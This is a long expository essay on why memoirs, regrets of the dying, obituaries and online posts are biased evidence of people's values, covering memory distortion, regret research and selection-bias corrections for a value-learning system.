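We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how much a learner should infer from a sentence such as "I always loved him". Suppose that everyone who wrongly remembered a changed feeling thought it had stayed the same, as most seem to have done. Then 89 percent of women with stable feelings would report no change, and so would 78 percent of women whose feelings had changed. A woman would therefore be only 1.14 times as likely to report no change if her feelings had been stable. For men both figures are 85 percent, so "I always loved her" is evidence that a man loves her now, but not evidence about whether his feelings changed.

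The earlier formula for the probability of a text therefore needs another term when the text is a memoir:

P(memoir | values then, values now, situation, audience)

A memoirist acted on the values she had at the time, but her descriptions and explanations of those actions are influenced by the values she has now. A learner that models her with only one set of values will confuse her past values with her present ones.

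People's memories of their own actions can shift as well. Association for Psychological Science's *To Know Thyself, Turn to Science* mentions an experiment in which the psychologist Michael Ross and colleagues gave students information about dental hygiene. Students who heard that frequent brushing was harmful then recalled brushing less often over the previous two weeks than students who heard that it was beneficial. The information came too late to change how often they had brushed during those weeks.

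#### When people remember improvement

Memory can make the past resemble the present, but it can also exaggerate how much a person has changed. Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984) studied this with a study-skills course of a kind that seems to have little effect on students' results. All the students rated their skills, and then some took the course while the others went on a waiting list. Three weeks later, both groups tried to recall their original ratings. Those who had taken the course remembered rating their skills lower than they actually had, while those on the waiting list made no systematic error. The course didn't improve exam results, yet six months later the students who had taken it remembered their results as better than they were, according to PsyBlog. They had expected to improve, and both errors made it seem that they had.

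Karney and Coombs (2000), in *Memory Bias in Long-Term Close Relationships*, compared wives' memories of their marriages with the ratings the same wives had given over twenty years. By ten years, the wives' ratings had fallen, but they remembered the past as worse than they had rated it at the time, so the present looked like a significant improvement. At twenty years, they still remembered the past too negatively, but they now remembered it as similar to the present.

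This can give a result coded from a memoir the wrong sign. Suppose a wife rated her marriage 8 out of 10 at the start and 7 ten years later, but now remembers the start as a 6. She would write that the marriage had improved, though her ratings had fallen. If she had given up a job abroad during those years for her husband's sake, a learner might conclude that the sacrifice had improved the marriage.

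Newlyweds misremember how their marriages have changed within a few years. Twice a year for two and a half years, Karney and colleagues asked couples how their marriage had changed lately. The couples nearly always reported stability or decline, but at the end they remembered every one of those half-years as an improvement. Surprisingly, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Convention Coverage*, they remembered the distant past more accurately than the recent past. The pattern people see across a whole marriage may also come partly from memory. The psychologists Karney and Bradbury note that long-term studies have failed to confirm the old belief that satisfaction falls in the middle of a marriage and then recovers. In one of these, a forty-year study of college men and their wives, the couples remembered such a dip and recovery, but their ratings at the time hadn't followed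 it.

Unhappy couples can remember their past as worse than it was. Schacter describes a study of nearly four hundred Michigan couples over their first years of marriage. Men whose marriages became unhappier remembered the beginning as bad, although they had said at the time that they were happy.

Ross's explanation is that people hold theories about which of their traits last and which events change them, and use these theories to fill in the past. A learner could therefore try to predict an author's errors from her theory of her own life. A woman who believes that religion saved her will probably make her earlier life too bleak, while one who is proud of her loyalty will probably underestimate her past doubts. The corrections would be rough because the size of the errors varies a lot. In *Assessment of two different types of bias*, Schiekirka and colleagues found that medical students remembered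 their starting skills as only slightly worse than they had rated them. In *Quality Assessment and Modulating Factors on Self-Regulatory Behavior in Peer-Assisted Medical Learning*, most of the errors among 335 participants were in the opposite direction.

Psychologists disagree about why people criticise their earlier selves. Anne Wilson and Michael Ross (2001), in *From chump to champ*, argued that people do it to feel better about themselves now. They found that people criticised their distant past selves even when ratings from the time showed no improvement since. On this account, the distortion should be largest for the traits people care most about, which would make memoirs less reliable as evidence of values. *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals* (2024) reports six experiments with 1,796 participants and no evidence of such a motive. It proposes instead that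 people are rewarded more for good traits than for bad ones, so the good ones tend to last. The differences between a past self and the present one would then mostly be faults that the person has dropped. If this is right, more of the self-criticism in memoirs may be true.

### Lives as stories

A memoirist also has to arrange what she remembers. McAdams thinks people do this whether or not they write. In his account, adults develop a narrative identity, an evolving story about how they became who they are and where they are going, which gives their lives some unity and purpose. Bluck and Liao (2013) similarly describe people connecting the events of their lives to create and update an identity.

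McAdams studies life stories by asking people about the chapters, high points, low points and turning points of their lives. His coders look for redemption sequences, in which something bad leads to something good, and contamination sequences, in which something good turns bad. A man who says that losing his job led him to become a nurse has told a redemption story. In a 2001 study of 74 middle-aged adults and 125 students, McAdams and colleagues found that people who told more redemption stories tended to report greater well-being. McAdams also found that these stories were especially common among American adults who are strongly committed to helping the next generation.

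Redemption stories can mislead a learner because they change what an event seems to have been worth. A man who became a nurse after losing his job may write that losing it was the best thing that ever happened to him. This doesn't mean that he wanted to lose it, or that he would want an assistant to arrange for him to lose another. He may simply value nursing. The story also makes his path look deliberate, because he has little reason to mention the nine other jobs he may have applied for before a hospital hired him.

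The way people divide credit makes this worse. Greenwald (1980) compared the self to a historian who revises the record, and one of the biases he listed was a tendency to take responsibility for good outcomes but not for bad ones. In a coded memoir, successes would then appear in the action column and failures in the situation column, as things that happened to the author. The learner would count the successes as choices and leave out the choices that led to the failures. Darwin's account of the Beagle is an exception, since he gives luck more credit than the letters support, but authors can also play down their successes to please readers.

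In his 2004 essay "Against Narrativity", the philosopher Galen Strawson denies both that everyone experiences their life as a story and that everyone ought to. He contrasts Diachronic people, who feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the future, with Episodic people, who don't. Strawson counts himself among the Episodic. He knows that he has a past, but has no sense of his life as a story and takes little interest in it as one. He also worries that the more people retell their lives, the less accurately they understand themselves, because each retelling can alter the memory.

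His evidence is mainly his own experience and that of writers such as Montaigne, so it doesn't show how common Episodic people are. But one honest exception is enough to refute a claim about everyone, and McAdams's interviews can't easily rule one out, because anyone asked for chapters and turning points will supply some. Memoir has the same problem, because an Episodic person who writes one has to give it a beginning and an end, and readers may then attribute a lifelong plan to someone who never had one. Learners would make this mistake most often with careers, where long-term plans matter most.

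Even so, a doubtful story about the past can be good evidence about the future. In 2013 William Dunlop and Jessica Tracy reported on newly sober alcoholics who had described their last drink. Those who described it as the start of a positive change in themselves were more likely to stay sober over the following months than those who didn't. The story may have helped them, or those who were already doing better may have found it easier to tell. Either way, it gave information about them that a record of their past drinking wouldn't have.

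### What authors and families take out

When Darwin's son Francis published his father's autobiography in 1887, five years after Darwin's death, the family had cut a number of passages, many about religion or people Darwin had known. Darwin's widow, Emma, had asked Francis to remove a sentence that compared children's belief in God to a monkey's fear of snakes. Darwin's granddaughter Nora Barlow restored the missing passages, nearly six thousand words, in 1958, in a book that also included his notes on marriage. For seventy years, then, a learner would have had a poor idea of Darwin's views on religion, and could not have told from the text that anything was missing.

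A publisher's lawyers may also ask an author to remove an accusation against someone who could sue, such as a former husband or employer. In England and the United States nobody can libel the dead, so authors can be franker about a dead father than about a living sister. These cuts affect the reasons for decisions more than the decisions themselves. For example, an author can safely write that she left her husband in 1994, but may have to leave out what he did.

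Publishers also decide whose memoirs appear at all, which limits what a learner can conclude about anyone else.

### Memoir against diary

Some parts of a memoir are much more accurate than others. Darwin's autobiography describes how he arrived at natural selection, and his notebooks from the time survive. He recalls opening his first notebook on the subject in July 1837 and reading Malthus's essay on population in October 1838. The notebooks date his reading of Malthus to 28 September, so after 38 years he was wrong by a few days. But he claims to have begun "without any theory", by collecting facts on a large scale, whereas the notebooks are full of theory from the beginning, including a sketch of species branching like a tree. He remembered the dates better than his reasoning, which he described in the way his contemporaries thought a good scientist should work.

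People can also remember the general character of a period while getting its episodes wrong. In 1973 John Dean, a former White House lawyer, testified in great detail about his meetings with President Nixon. When recordings became available, the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared them with the testimony. Dean's account of a meeting held nine months before he testified was wrong in almost every detail. He remembered Nixon opening the meeting by praising his work, but Nixon had not done so. Yet Dean was right that Nixon knew about the Watergate cover-up. A learner might therefore put more trust in a memoirist's statement that she often worked through the weekend than in her account of the weekend when she decided to stop.

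Admissions that harm the author are also better evidence than most of a memoir, because people are unlikely to invent them. But how damaging an admission is depends on who the author is now and on what readers already know. Admitting old misdeeds can do little harm. *I'm Not the Person I Used to Be* reports that people judged their own lies and emotional harms more wrong the longer ago they happened, and more wrong still if they felt they had been a very different person at the time. Condemning such acts can make the present self look better. In his *Confessions*, for example, Rousseau admits that as a youth he stole a ribbon and blamed a maid for it, and he presents his remorse as lifelong. His admission that he left his five children at a foundling hospital looks far more damaging, but Voltaire had already exposed this in an anonymous pamphlet in 1764, before Rousseau wrote most of the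 book. Rousseau therefore had less to lose by admitting it and more to gain by explaining it.

A memoir best records the standard by which its author judges a life at the time of writing. Darwin regretted that he had almost lost his taste for music and poetry, and thought that if he could live again he would make time for both every week. This is good evidence of what he valued at 67, but it doesn't show that he neglected his own values at 40, when he may have been content to give up concerts for studying barnacles. Errors of memory can be informative in the same way. Karney and Coombs found that the amount of bias in wives' memories at ten years predicted how their satisfaction changed over the next ten, and they suggest that such bias may help people stay satisfied.

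Unlike a memoir, a diary gives reasons that the author couldn't have adjusted to fit the result, as other written deliberation does, and it often mentions options that later came to nothing. But many diarists write only now and then, and they may write more about one bad evening than about a good month. They also leave out what they take for granted. Someone who writes every night about hating her training may never mention why she is doing it, and a learner could miss her goal because it comes at the end, a mistake that Steinhardt and Evans described. A memoirist is likely to explain the goal and say whether she reached it.

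Memoirs are most useful when read with letters and diaries from the time. A learner can take dates and results from the memoir, then look for the reasons and the rejected options in what the person wrote just before each decision. In his autobiography, Darwin gives the date of his wedding and calls his wife, Emma, his greatest blessing. He was writing for their children, so he would probably have said this whatever he had given up for her. He doesn't mention the notes in which he had weighed marriage against travel, books and time.

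## Regrets, deathbed reflections and obituaries

At 67, Darwin wrote that he should have made time for music and poetry, judging his life by how it had turned out. Many people trust such late judgements more than anything a person says earlier, and they trust those of the dying most. One sentence from a deathbed seems to sum up decades of choices, including the kinds people make so rarely that there is little behaviour to learn from.

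### How Bronnie Ware compiled her list

The best-known collection of late judgements comes from Bronnie Ware, an Australian who spent several years caring for dying people. According to Idea Champions' *The Five Regrets of the Dying* (2013), she looked after patients in the last twelve weeks of their lives, asked what they regretted or would do differently, and noticed that the same themes kept coming up. She published five of them on her blog and later in a book. Her patients wished that they had:

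- had the courage to live a life true to themselves, not the life others expected
- not worked so hard
- had the courage to express their feelings
- stayed in touch with their friends
- let themselves be happier

Ware called the first regret the most common, and the summary by All About Estates adds that every man she nursed shared the second.

Ware picked out the themes herself, from conversations with people who depended on her. She didn't choose a known number of people by a stated rule, ask them all the same question, or count the answers, as a survey would. A reader therefore can't tell whether "most common" means 60 percent of her patients or 15. A note to a reprint of Ware's article describes the book as a memoir of her own life and how her patients' regrets transformed it, so it shares the weaknesses of memory of other memoirs.

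Her question also combined regrets with things people would do differently. The psychologists Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, point out that people can name something they would do differently without regretting it. Someone may wish he had bought Apple shares in the 1970s but not blame himself for failing to.

The list of five regrets may still be right. The programmer and investor Paul Graham found it plausible, and noted in *The Top of My Todo List* (2012) that all five are errors of omission. But working too hard is an action, and it counts as an omission only if one describes it as neglecting the family. Gilovich and Medvec faced the same difficulty with people who regretted joining the Navy at 18, because these people might regret the Navy itself or everything it kept them from doing. The researchers classified each regret by what the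 person emphasised.

### Things done and things left undone

Gilovich and Medvec proposed that people regret their actions more at first and their failures to act more later. They wanted to explain why people looking back on their lives seem to regret mostly what they didn't do. In an earlier experiment, 92 percent of people had thought that a man who lost money by switching shares would feel more regret than a man who lost the same amount by keeping his.

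They tested this with several small samples. *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023) repeated one of the studies with visitors to a Chicago science museum.

| People asked | What they considered | Share that concerned inaction |
|---|---|---|
| 60 adults in Syracuse, New York | Which kind of regret is greater, over their lives | 75% |
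| 30 adults around Chicago | Their biggest regret of each kind, over their lives | 70% |
| 77 students, university staff, retired professors and nursing-home residents | Their biggest regrets, in their own words | 63% of regrets |
| 32 adults in Ithaca, New York | The past week | 47% |
| The same 32 adults | Their whole lives | 84% |
| 1,284 museum visitors | The last few days | 42% |
| 1,316 other museum visitors | Their whole lives | 49% |

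The museum visitors also put more weight on inaction when they considered their whole lives, but the shift was only seven points, and their lifelong regrets split almost evenly between action and inaction. Richardson and Gilovich suggest that this is because many visitors were children, who have had less time to miss chances. That is plausible, but the 84 percent came from 27 people out of 32, so chance may have inflated it. *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction* (Yeung, 2021) repeated the work with 988 people online. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in an index of replications, reports weaker effects in three of the studies and no support in the one that compared people's own recent and lifelong regrets.

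Counting regrets also doesn't show how strong they are. In the survey behind *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, people listed more inactions than actions but regretted the actions slightly more intensely, and regrets about inaction didn't grow stronger with time. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had objected that most old regrets about inaction are wistful and not very painful. He then tested this with Gilovich and Medvec, and they reached a partial agreement in *Varieties of regret*. Regrets about actions mostly brought "hot" emotions such as anger, while regrets about inaction brought wistfulness in some cases and despair in others. Wistfulness about never learning the piano, for example, doesn't show that someone would have given up even one summer to learn it.

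The 77 people who answered in their own words described 213 regrets. The most common were missed education and failing to seize the moment (21 each), followed by rushing into something too soon (17) and spending too little time with friends and relatives (15). Nobody regretted time spent on a hobby or skill, even one they had given up, but 11 people regretted not pursuing an interest. Only 21 of the 77 were retired professors or nursing-home residents. In this older group, 74 percent of regrets were about things they had not done, compared with 61 percent among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

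### Regrets by area of life

Mike Morrison and Neal Roese telephoned a representative sample of 370 American adults, aged 19 to 103 according to Time's *Survey*. They asked each person to describe one regret and say when it happened, whether it concerned an action or an inaction, and whether it could still be put right. HealthDay's *When Americans Think of Regrets, Love Tops List* reports that 18 percent of the regrets concerned romance, 16 percent family, 13 percent education, 12 percent career, 10 percent money and 9 percent parenting. Kellogg School of Management's *Romantic regrets* (2011) reports that regrets about action and inaction were about equally common, but that people held on to regrets about inaction for longer.

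The school also says that 44 percent of women and 19 percent of men had regrets about romance, which can't be right if romance made up only 18 percent of all regrets. Hawthorne, in *The Biggest Regret of All*, counts 207 women and 163 men in the sample, so those percentages imply that 33 percent of all regrets were in this category. That share fits romance and family combined, which is how HealthDay describes the figure.

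People tended to regret what they lacked. Those without a partner were the most likely to have regrets about romance, and those with little education often regretted not having more. Highly educated people had the most regrets about their careers, but they probably also had more careers to choose from, so this doesn't show that they care more about work than other people do.

Roese and Summerville's *What We Regret Most . . . and Why* combined eleven earlier rankings of regrets. Education came first, followed by career, romance, parenting, the self and leisure. They explain this order mainly by opportunity, arguing that people feel more regret in areas where they see more of it. Education ranks high on this account because an American can go back to college at almost any age.

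This limits what a learner can infer about people's values from their regrets. In a crude model, the strength of a regret is the value lost multiplied by the chance the person thinks he had of preventing the loss. If a man's health matters to him at 10 but he thinks he had only a 0.1 chance of keeping it, his regret has a strength of 1. If a degree matters to him at 4 and he thinks he had a 0.8 chance of getting one, that regret has a strength of 3.2, so he will talk about the degree. Gilovich and Medvec's data are consistent with this, since only 10 of the 213 regrets concerned events beyond the person's control, such as having polio as a child. A learner has to correct for opportunity before it ranks people's values by their regrets, just as it has to know which jobs someone could have had before it infers her values from the job she took.

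### Ideals and duties

In *The ideal road not taken* (2018), Shai Davidai and Thomas Gilovich drew a different distinction, between a person's ideal self, who he hopes to become, and his ought self, who he thinks he has a duty to be. Someone who never wrote his novel has fallen short of his ideal self, while someone who never visited his sick uncle has fallen short of his ought self. In six studies with several hundred people, the most lasting regrets more often concerned ideals. Asked for their single biggest regret, 76 percent of participants named a failure to live up to an ideal and 24 percent a failure of duty.

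Davidai and Gilovich attribute this partly to how people cope with their regrets, acting sooner to put right a failure of duty. Quartz's *A new study on the psychology of persistent regrets* gives Davidai's example of someone who forgets a friend's birthday, feels guilty and can't easily leave the matter alone. An unwritten novel causes no such discomfort on any given day, so people keep putting it off.

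Failures of duty may therefore be rare among late regrets because people took them seriously enough to repair the damage. A learner that counted only old people's regrets would conclude that they cared little about duty. Ware's most common regret, about living as others expected, needs the same caution. A woman who looked after her mother for ten years and never lived abroad may well regret at 80 that she didn't travel. This shows that she valued travel, but not that she valued it more than her mother's care, because she never had to live with having left. The Psychologist reports that Davidai and Gilovich don't advise everyone to seize the day. They think people who care most about duty should think twice before doing so.

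### What people write when they are dying

Most readers of Ware's list judge it by imagining their own deathbed. In *Dying Is Unexpectedly Positive* (2017), Amelia Goranson and colleagues tested how well people can do this. They compared blog posts by people dying of cancer or ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the body, with posts by healthy people asked to imagine such a diagnosis. They also compared the last words of death-row prisoners with last words that other people invented for them. In both comparisons, the real texts contained more positive and fewer negative emotion words than the imagined ones. The patients' posts also became more positive as death approached.

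So healthy people's guesses about what the dying feel are a poor substitute for what the dying write, and it is weak evidence for a list of regrets that it seems right to healthy people. But Goranson and colleagues counted emotion words, and a cheerful post can contain a serious regret. The patients were also writing for readers, many presumably friends and relatives they wanted to comfort, and some patients in despair may have stopped posting.

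Research gives some support to the idea that regret becomes milder with age. HealthDay's *Older Adults Have Fewer Regrets, Study Says* describes a survey of 90 Americans aged 21 to 89, in which older people reported fewer recent regrets and felt less strongly about them. Ware asked her patients about regrets. If she had asked what they were glad to have done, she would have had a different list, and a learner might have learned just as much from it.

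### What obituaries praise

Obituaries also judge whole lives, but survivors write them. *An exploration of basic human values in 38 million obituaries* (Markowitz, Mazzuchi and colleagues, 2025) analysed American obituaries from 1998 to 2024 on Legacy.com, a website that hosts notices for about 70 percent of deaths in the United States. The average obituary was 175 words long.

The researchers used a dictionary of 1,068 words, each linked to one of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. A program checked whether each obituary contained words for each value. Words for tradition, which covers religion and custom, appeared in 80.17 percent of obituaries, and words for benevolence, or care for the people one is close to, in 75.73 percent. Universalism, meaning concern for all people and for nature, appeared in 36.07 percent, self-direction in 29.68 percent and hedonism in 28.29 percent.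 Achievement, power, security, conformity and stimulation each appeared in fewer than a quarter.

These percentages depend on how common the listed words are in any text of that length. If one word in a hundred came from a given list, an average obituary would have about an 83 percent chance of containing at least one word from it. At one word in a thousand, the chance would be 16 percent. So the figures don't show that Americans value tradition more than twice as much as universalism.

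The words used to identify values can also be misleading. The terms the researchers examined for tradition included "ceremony", so announcing a funeral may be enough to count as valuing tradition. The terms for security include "surviving", which obituaries use to list relatives. In one example sentence about a "devoted wife and mother", the nouns themselves appear to count as benevolence. In another, a woman's "fight" counts as power.

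Men's obituaries referred more to conformity, achievement and power, and women's more to benevolence and hedonism. Obituaries of older people referred more to tradition and conformity, and less to self-direction and benevolence, than those of younger people. The values in men's obituaries also varied more with age. All these differences were small. The largest between men and women was in conformity, with a correlation of 0.136, so gender accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation. Even this difference may partly reflect military service, because the conformity words include "served", which counts whatever a person's reason for enlisting, and obituaries that mentioned military service scored higher on conformity.

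Cheong and Alfano, in *To Honor our Heroes*, a study of Australian soldiers' obituaries, treat the obituary as a ritual. Because one must not speak ill of the dead, it shows what counts as a good person of a particular kind in a particular community. On this view, Markowitz and colleagues measured what survivors praise, and a learner needs to estimate

P(obituary | values of the dead person, values of the survivors, customs of the genre)

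Families write much of an obituary out of custom. If survivors call 90 percent of devoted grandmothers "devoted", and also 75 percent of the rest, the word raises the odds that a grandmother was devoted by a factor of only 1.2. Few families would write that a man never forgave the council for closing the library unless it were true, so that sentence would be much stronger evidence about him. A program that counts common words discards sentences like this.

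The pandemic shows that obituaries can change a lot without any change in how people lived. Three months after it began, the benevolence score of obituaries had fallen by 0.37 standard deviations, and four years later it was still 0.20 below where it had been. People who died in April 2020 had lived almost their whole lives before the pandemic, so the drop is very unlikely to mean that they had cared less for others. Markowitz and colleagues cite evidence that kindness increased in those years, and suggest that isolation made it harder for the bereaved to see and describe. A change in who was dying may also have contributed.

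Survivors' praise is still useful for showing what a community admires, much as forum verdicts show what a community will tolerate. But people can admire values they don't live by, as when someone who never goes to church praises a neighbour's piety at a funeral.

### What hindsight can and can't see

People looking back on their lives know things they didn't know when they made their choices. A medical student can only guess what thirty years of practice will be like, so her judgement of that life at 70 deserves more weight than her forecast at 20. By then she also has less reason to impress anyone, because she no longer needs a job, a promotion or a spouse. This helps only partly, since dying people still have an audience. A father may tell his children that he wishes he had worked less because he is sorry, or because he knows they would like to hear it.

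However, she knows only one of the options from experience. She has lived through the drawbacks of medicine, but not those of the music career she gave up for it. Gilovich and Medvec point out that people who regret an action are troubled only by what actually happened, while people who regret not acting can imagine any number of good things that might have followed if they had. They can keep adding to these for the rest of their lives.

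People's reasons for not acting also seem weaker with time. In research that Gilovich and Medvec describe, Cornell students and graduates estimated how much an extra demanding course would have hurt their grades, sleep and social life. Graduates who had finished about three and a half years earlier estimated less harm than current students did.

An invented case shows how this can produce regret without any change in values. A man of 25 has a place at a conservatoire and an offer from an accounting firm. A successful career in music would be worth 10 to him and a failed one −5, while accounting is worth 2. He thinks he has a 10 percent chance of success, so music is worth

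0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5

and he becomes an accountant. At 70 he has forgotten how good the other applicants were, and puts his chance at 60 percent. Music is now worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4

so he regrets his choice, though all three values are exactly what they were. A learner that took the regret at face value would conclude that he cared more about music than his decision suggested. If he had written down the odds at 25, it could avoid the mistake.

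*New psychology research uncovers a “hidden source” of regret* (Sanchez, 2022) describes research by Daniel Feiler and Johannes Müller-Trede which suggests that people regret a decision less when they can see how the option they rejected turned out. This is easy with shares, but the accountant will never find out what kind of musician he would have been, and some of his regret may come from not knowing.

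The psychologist Laura Carstensen argues that people who expect to have little time left prioritize emotionally meaningful goals, while those who expect a long future invest more in knowledge and new contacts. In experiments she and her colleagues ran, older people were more likely than younger ones to choose to spend free time with someone close to them. Younger people made the same choice when they imagined that they were about to move far away, and older people's preference largely disappeared when they imagined a medical advance that would give them twenty more healthy years. If the time people expect to have left can change their preferences this much, what they value on their deathbeds is a poor guide to how a 35-year-old should spend a week.

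The second regret on Ware's list is having worked too hard. A man who feels this at 80 has paid off the mortgage and raised the children, so he would value another year with his wife far more than another year's wages. At 40, he might have lost the house without the overtime. We also can't tell from his regret how much less he should have worked, or what the family should have gone without.

A learner should give most weight to judgements made late in life about what a person lived through. If someone who practised law for forty years writes "I hated the law", that is strong evidence, but his claim that "I would have been happy as a musician" is a guess, and may be a worse one than he could have made at 25.

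### Choices that change the person who makes them

Perfect memory and full information would not solve a problem that the philosopher L. A. Paul describes in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines that you can become a vampire. Your friends who have already done it say that life as a vampire is wonderful, that you can't understand it until you try it, and that they would never go back. But they are vampires now, so they judge that life by what vampires enjoy.

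Paul thinks that some real choices, such as having a child, resemble this one in two ways. People can't know what the experience will be like until they have it, so they can't assign a value to that beforehand. The experience can also change what they care about, so even an accurate forecast would not settle whether their earlier or later preferences should count. Other parents' reports don't solve this, because a woman can't tell from them how she herself would respond, and parenthood has already changed the people who give them.

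Suppose that a woman's values for the two lives depend on which one she leads:

| Standard | Life with a child | Life without a child |
|---|---|---|
| Hers now | 4 | 6 |
| Hers later, if she has a child | 8 | 3 |
| Hers later, if she doesn't | 4 | 7 |

Suppose a woman should not have a child by her present standards, but would later approve of whichever choice she made. Her later standards then give no single answer about what she should do. An absence of regret is then poor evidence that her choice was right, because the choice itself produced the approval.

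Paul's own suggestion is that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover who they would become. That respects the person's present point of view, but it asks about a taste for discovery, and many people who want children want children. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes instead that people give weight to both their present and their future values. In a simple version, let w be the weight on the woman's present values, with the rest going to the self she would become. The two lives are then worth

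with a child: 4w + 8(1 − w)
without a child: 6w + 7(1 − w)

She should have a child if w is less than one third. The calculation assumes that an 8 for the mother means as much as an 8 for the woman now, and no one knows how to check that. It also gives no way to choose w. Her writing can't settle that choice, though it might show which weight she would accept.

In many regrets the earlier and later selves agree, so this problem doesn't arise. If a man writes at 40 that he ought to ring his old friends, doesn't ring them, and is sorry at 80, he failed to meet a standard he held at both ages. An assistant that reminded him at 41 would be serving values he already had. But if he wrote at 40 that he loved his work and found his old friends dull, then by 80 either his values have changed or he misremembers. An assistant that acted on that regret at 41 would be overruling him on behalf of a later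 self who didn't yet exist. He may express the regret in the same words in both cases, so a learner needs to know what he wrote at 40.

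## Who writes, about what, and how to correct for it

A learner can check what a man wrote at 40 only if he wrote something and the text still exists. People never write down most of what they think about their friends, jobs and marriages, and what they do write down is not a random sample of their thoughts. This produces selection bias, a distortion that arises because people write about some lives and events and not others.

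The bias does most harm when a learner generalises. One woman's diary is evidence about her whether or not other people write. But one diary is rarely enough to show what she values, so the learner also relies on what similar people usually want, which it infers from the people who wrote. Her own diary is selective too. If she is a nurse who writes on 30 percent of her bad days at work and 5 percent of her good ones, then over 50 bad days and 200 good ones she will write roughly 15 unhappy entries and 10 happy ones, and a reader may conclude that she hates a job she mostly likes.

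### Two hundred posts about leaving a profession

An example shows how large the distortion can be and when a learner can undo it. Suppose 10,000 people have left a profession and 20 percent of them regret it. Of those with regrets, 6 percent post online about leaving, compared with 1 percent of those who are content.

| | Regret leaving | Content |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Posting rate | 6% | 1% |
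| Posts | 120 | 80 |
| People each post stands for | 16.7 | 100 |

Of the 200 posts, 60 percent express regret, which is three times the true share. To correct this, the learner weights each post by the inverse of its posting rate:

share with regrets = (120 ÷ 0.06) ÷ (120 ÷ 0.06 + 80 ÷ 0.01) = 2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 20%

The correction requires the learner to know the posting rates, or at least the ratio between them, and the posts don't reveal it. The same 200 posts would appear if 6,000 of the 10,000 regretted leaving and everyone posted at a rate of 2 percent. The answer depends heavily on the ratio the learner assumes:

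| Assumed ratio of posting rates (regretful to content) | Estimated share with regrets |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 to 1 | 33% |
| 6 to 1 | 20% |
| 12 to 1 | 11% |

Collecting more posts from the same forum wouldn't help, since they would arrive in the same proportions. Without any assumption about the rates, the posts show only that at least 120 people regret leaving and at least 80 don't, so the true share who regret it is between 1.2 and 99.2 percent.

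Weighting also fails when some people never post, because they leave nothing to weight. Suppose half of the 2,000 people with regrets signed agreements not to discuss their former employer, and the other half post at a rate of 12 percent. There are still 120 regretful posts, but dividing by 0.12 recovers only 1,000 people, and the estimated share with regrets falls to 11 percent. If the average rate for all 2,000 people, 6 percent, were somehow known, dividing by it would give the right number, but the posts would still contain only the reasons of people who were free to talk. If the silent half left after disputes with managers, a learner would never learn about those disputes.

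Posting is only one of the stages a text has to get through. The chance that a learner ever reads it is

P(someone writes it) × P(it reaches readers) × P(it survives) × P(a dataset builder keeps it)

where each probability assumes that the text got through the stages before. Because the terms multiply, a bias at one stage can strengthen a bias at another or partly cancel it.

### Who writes, and what prompts them

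Many people never use the forums that researchers study. In a survey of 5,022 US adults reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), 26 percent said they used Reddit. Those who do are not typical. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites figures from 2016 in which 71 percent of Reddit users were male, 59 percent were aged 18 to 29, and 43 percent called themselves liberal against 19 percent conservative. The site has grown since then, so the proportions may have changed.

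Only a small fraction of users describe their own lives. Reagle estimates in *Carefully Using ‘Big-but-Intimate Data’* (2026) that tens of thousands of people post their dilemmas on r/relationship_advice and r/AmItheAsshole, hundreds of thousands discuss them and millions read them. In 2022 r/relationship_advice had 6.9 million subscribers, and he counted 2,541 new posts there in 24 hours, or about one for every 2,700 subscribers (*Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, 2023).

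Pollsters would correct for the surplus of men by giving women's posts more weight. If 71 percent of posters were male and half the population is, a woman's post would count about 2.4 times as much as a man's. But this wouldn't correct the bias in the example of the lost profession. If regretful men and regretful women both post six times as often as contented ones, the weighted posts will still show 60 percent regret. Weighting by age and sex doesn't remove this bias because it comes from how people feel about their subject.

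What people write about also changes for reasons unrelated to how they live. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared monthly post counts in several kinds of Reddit community with those in 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting and r/houseplants. In the years before ChatGPT, posts in support communities for matters such as grief and relationships grew by an average of 11 percent a year relative to the hobby communities, while posts in communities for idle questions, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18 percent a year. A learner that used post counts to measure people's concerns would conclude that Americans were grieving more and becoming less curious each year. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that better search engines might explain the relative decline in idle questions. A change in where people look for comfort might explain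 the relative growth in support posts.

People can now ask a chatbot instead of posting in a public forum, which would remove their questions from the public record. Ibrahim and Zaki found no sign of this in 26 communities for practical advice on subjects such as law, money and health. In the six months after ChatGPT's launch, posts rose by an estimated 5 percent relative to hobby communities, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4 percent. The effect on more personal questions is harder to assess. The most private dilemmas may leave the forums first, because a machine that doesn't judge may be easier to confide in. Or posts about subjects such as grief may stay, because people want a person to respond. Posts in support communities fell by about 2 percent relative to hobby communities after the launch, but they had swung by more than that in earlier years, so we can't tell from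 these data which is happening.

### What editors print and what writers delete

Newspaper obituaries show most clearly how editors choose among lives. Robin Moremen and Cathy Cradduck studied obituaries in four American papers in the late 1990s. *How Will You be Remembered after You Die?* reports that the New York Times ran 7.69 times as many for men as for women, up from 4.02 times as many twenty years earlier. About 73 percent of the Chicago Tribune's obituaries were of men, according to Salon's *Six feet under and still ignored* (2006). Bill McDonald, the obituaries editor of the New York Times, has explained that his desk looks for people who made news, so its pages in 2018 reflected who had held power in 1955 or 1975, according to InsideHook's *New York Times Explains Why Most Obituaries Are Still of White Men*.

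Families are less selective, at least by sex. Legacy.com, the source of the 38 million obituaries Markowitz and colleagues analysed, says in *The New York Times Is Retroactively Publishing Great Women's Obituaries* that the notices families pay for are split about evenly between men and women. These notices still leave out people whose relatives couldn't afford one and people with no relatives to write one.

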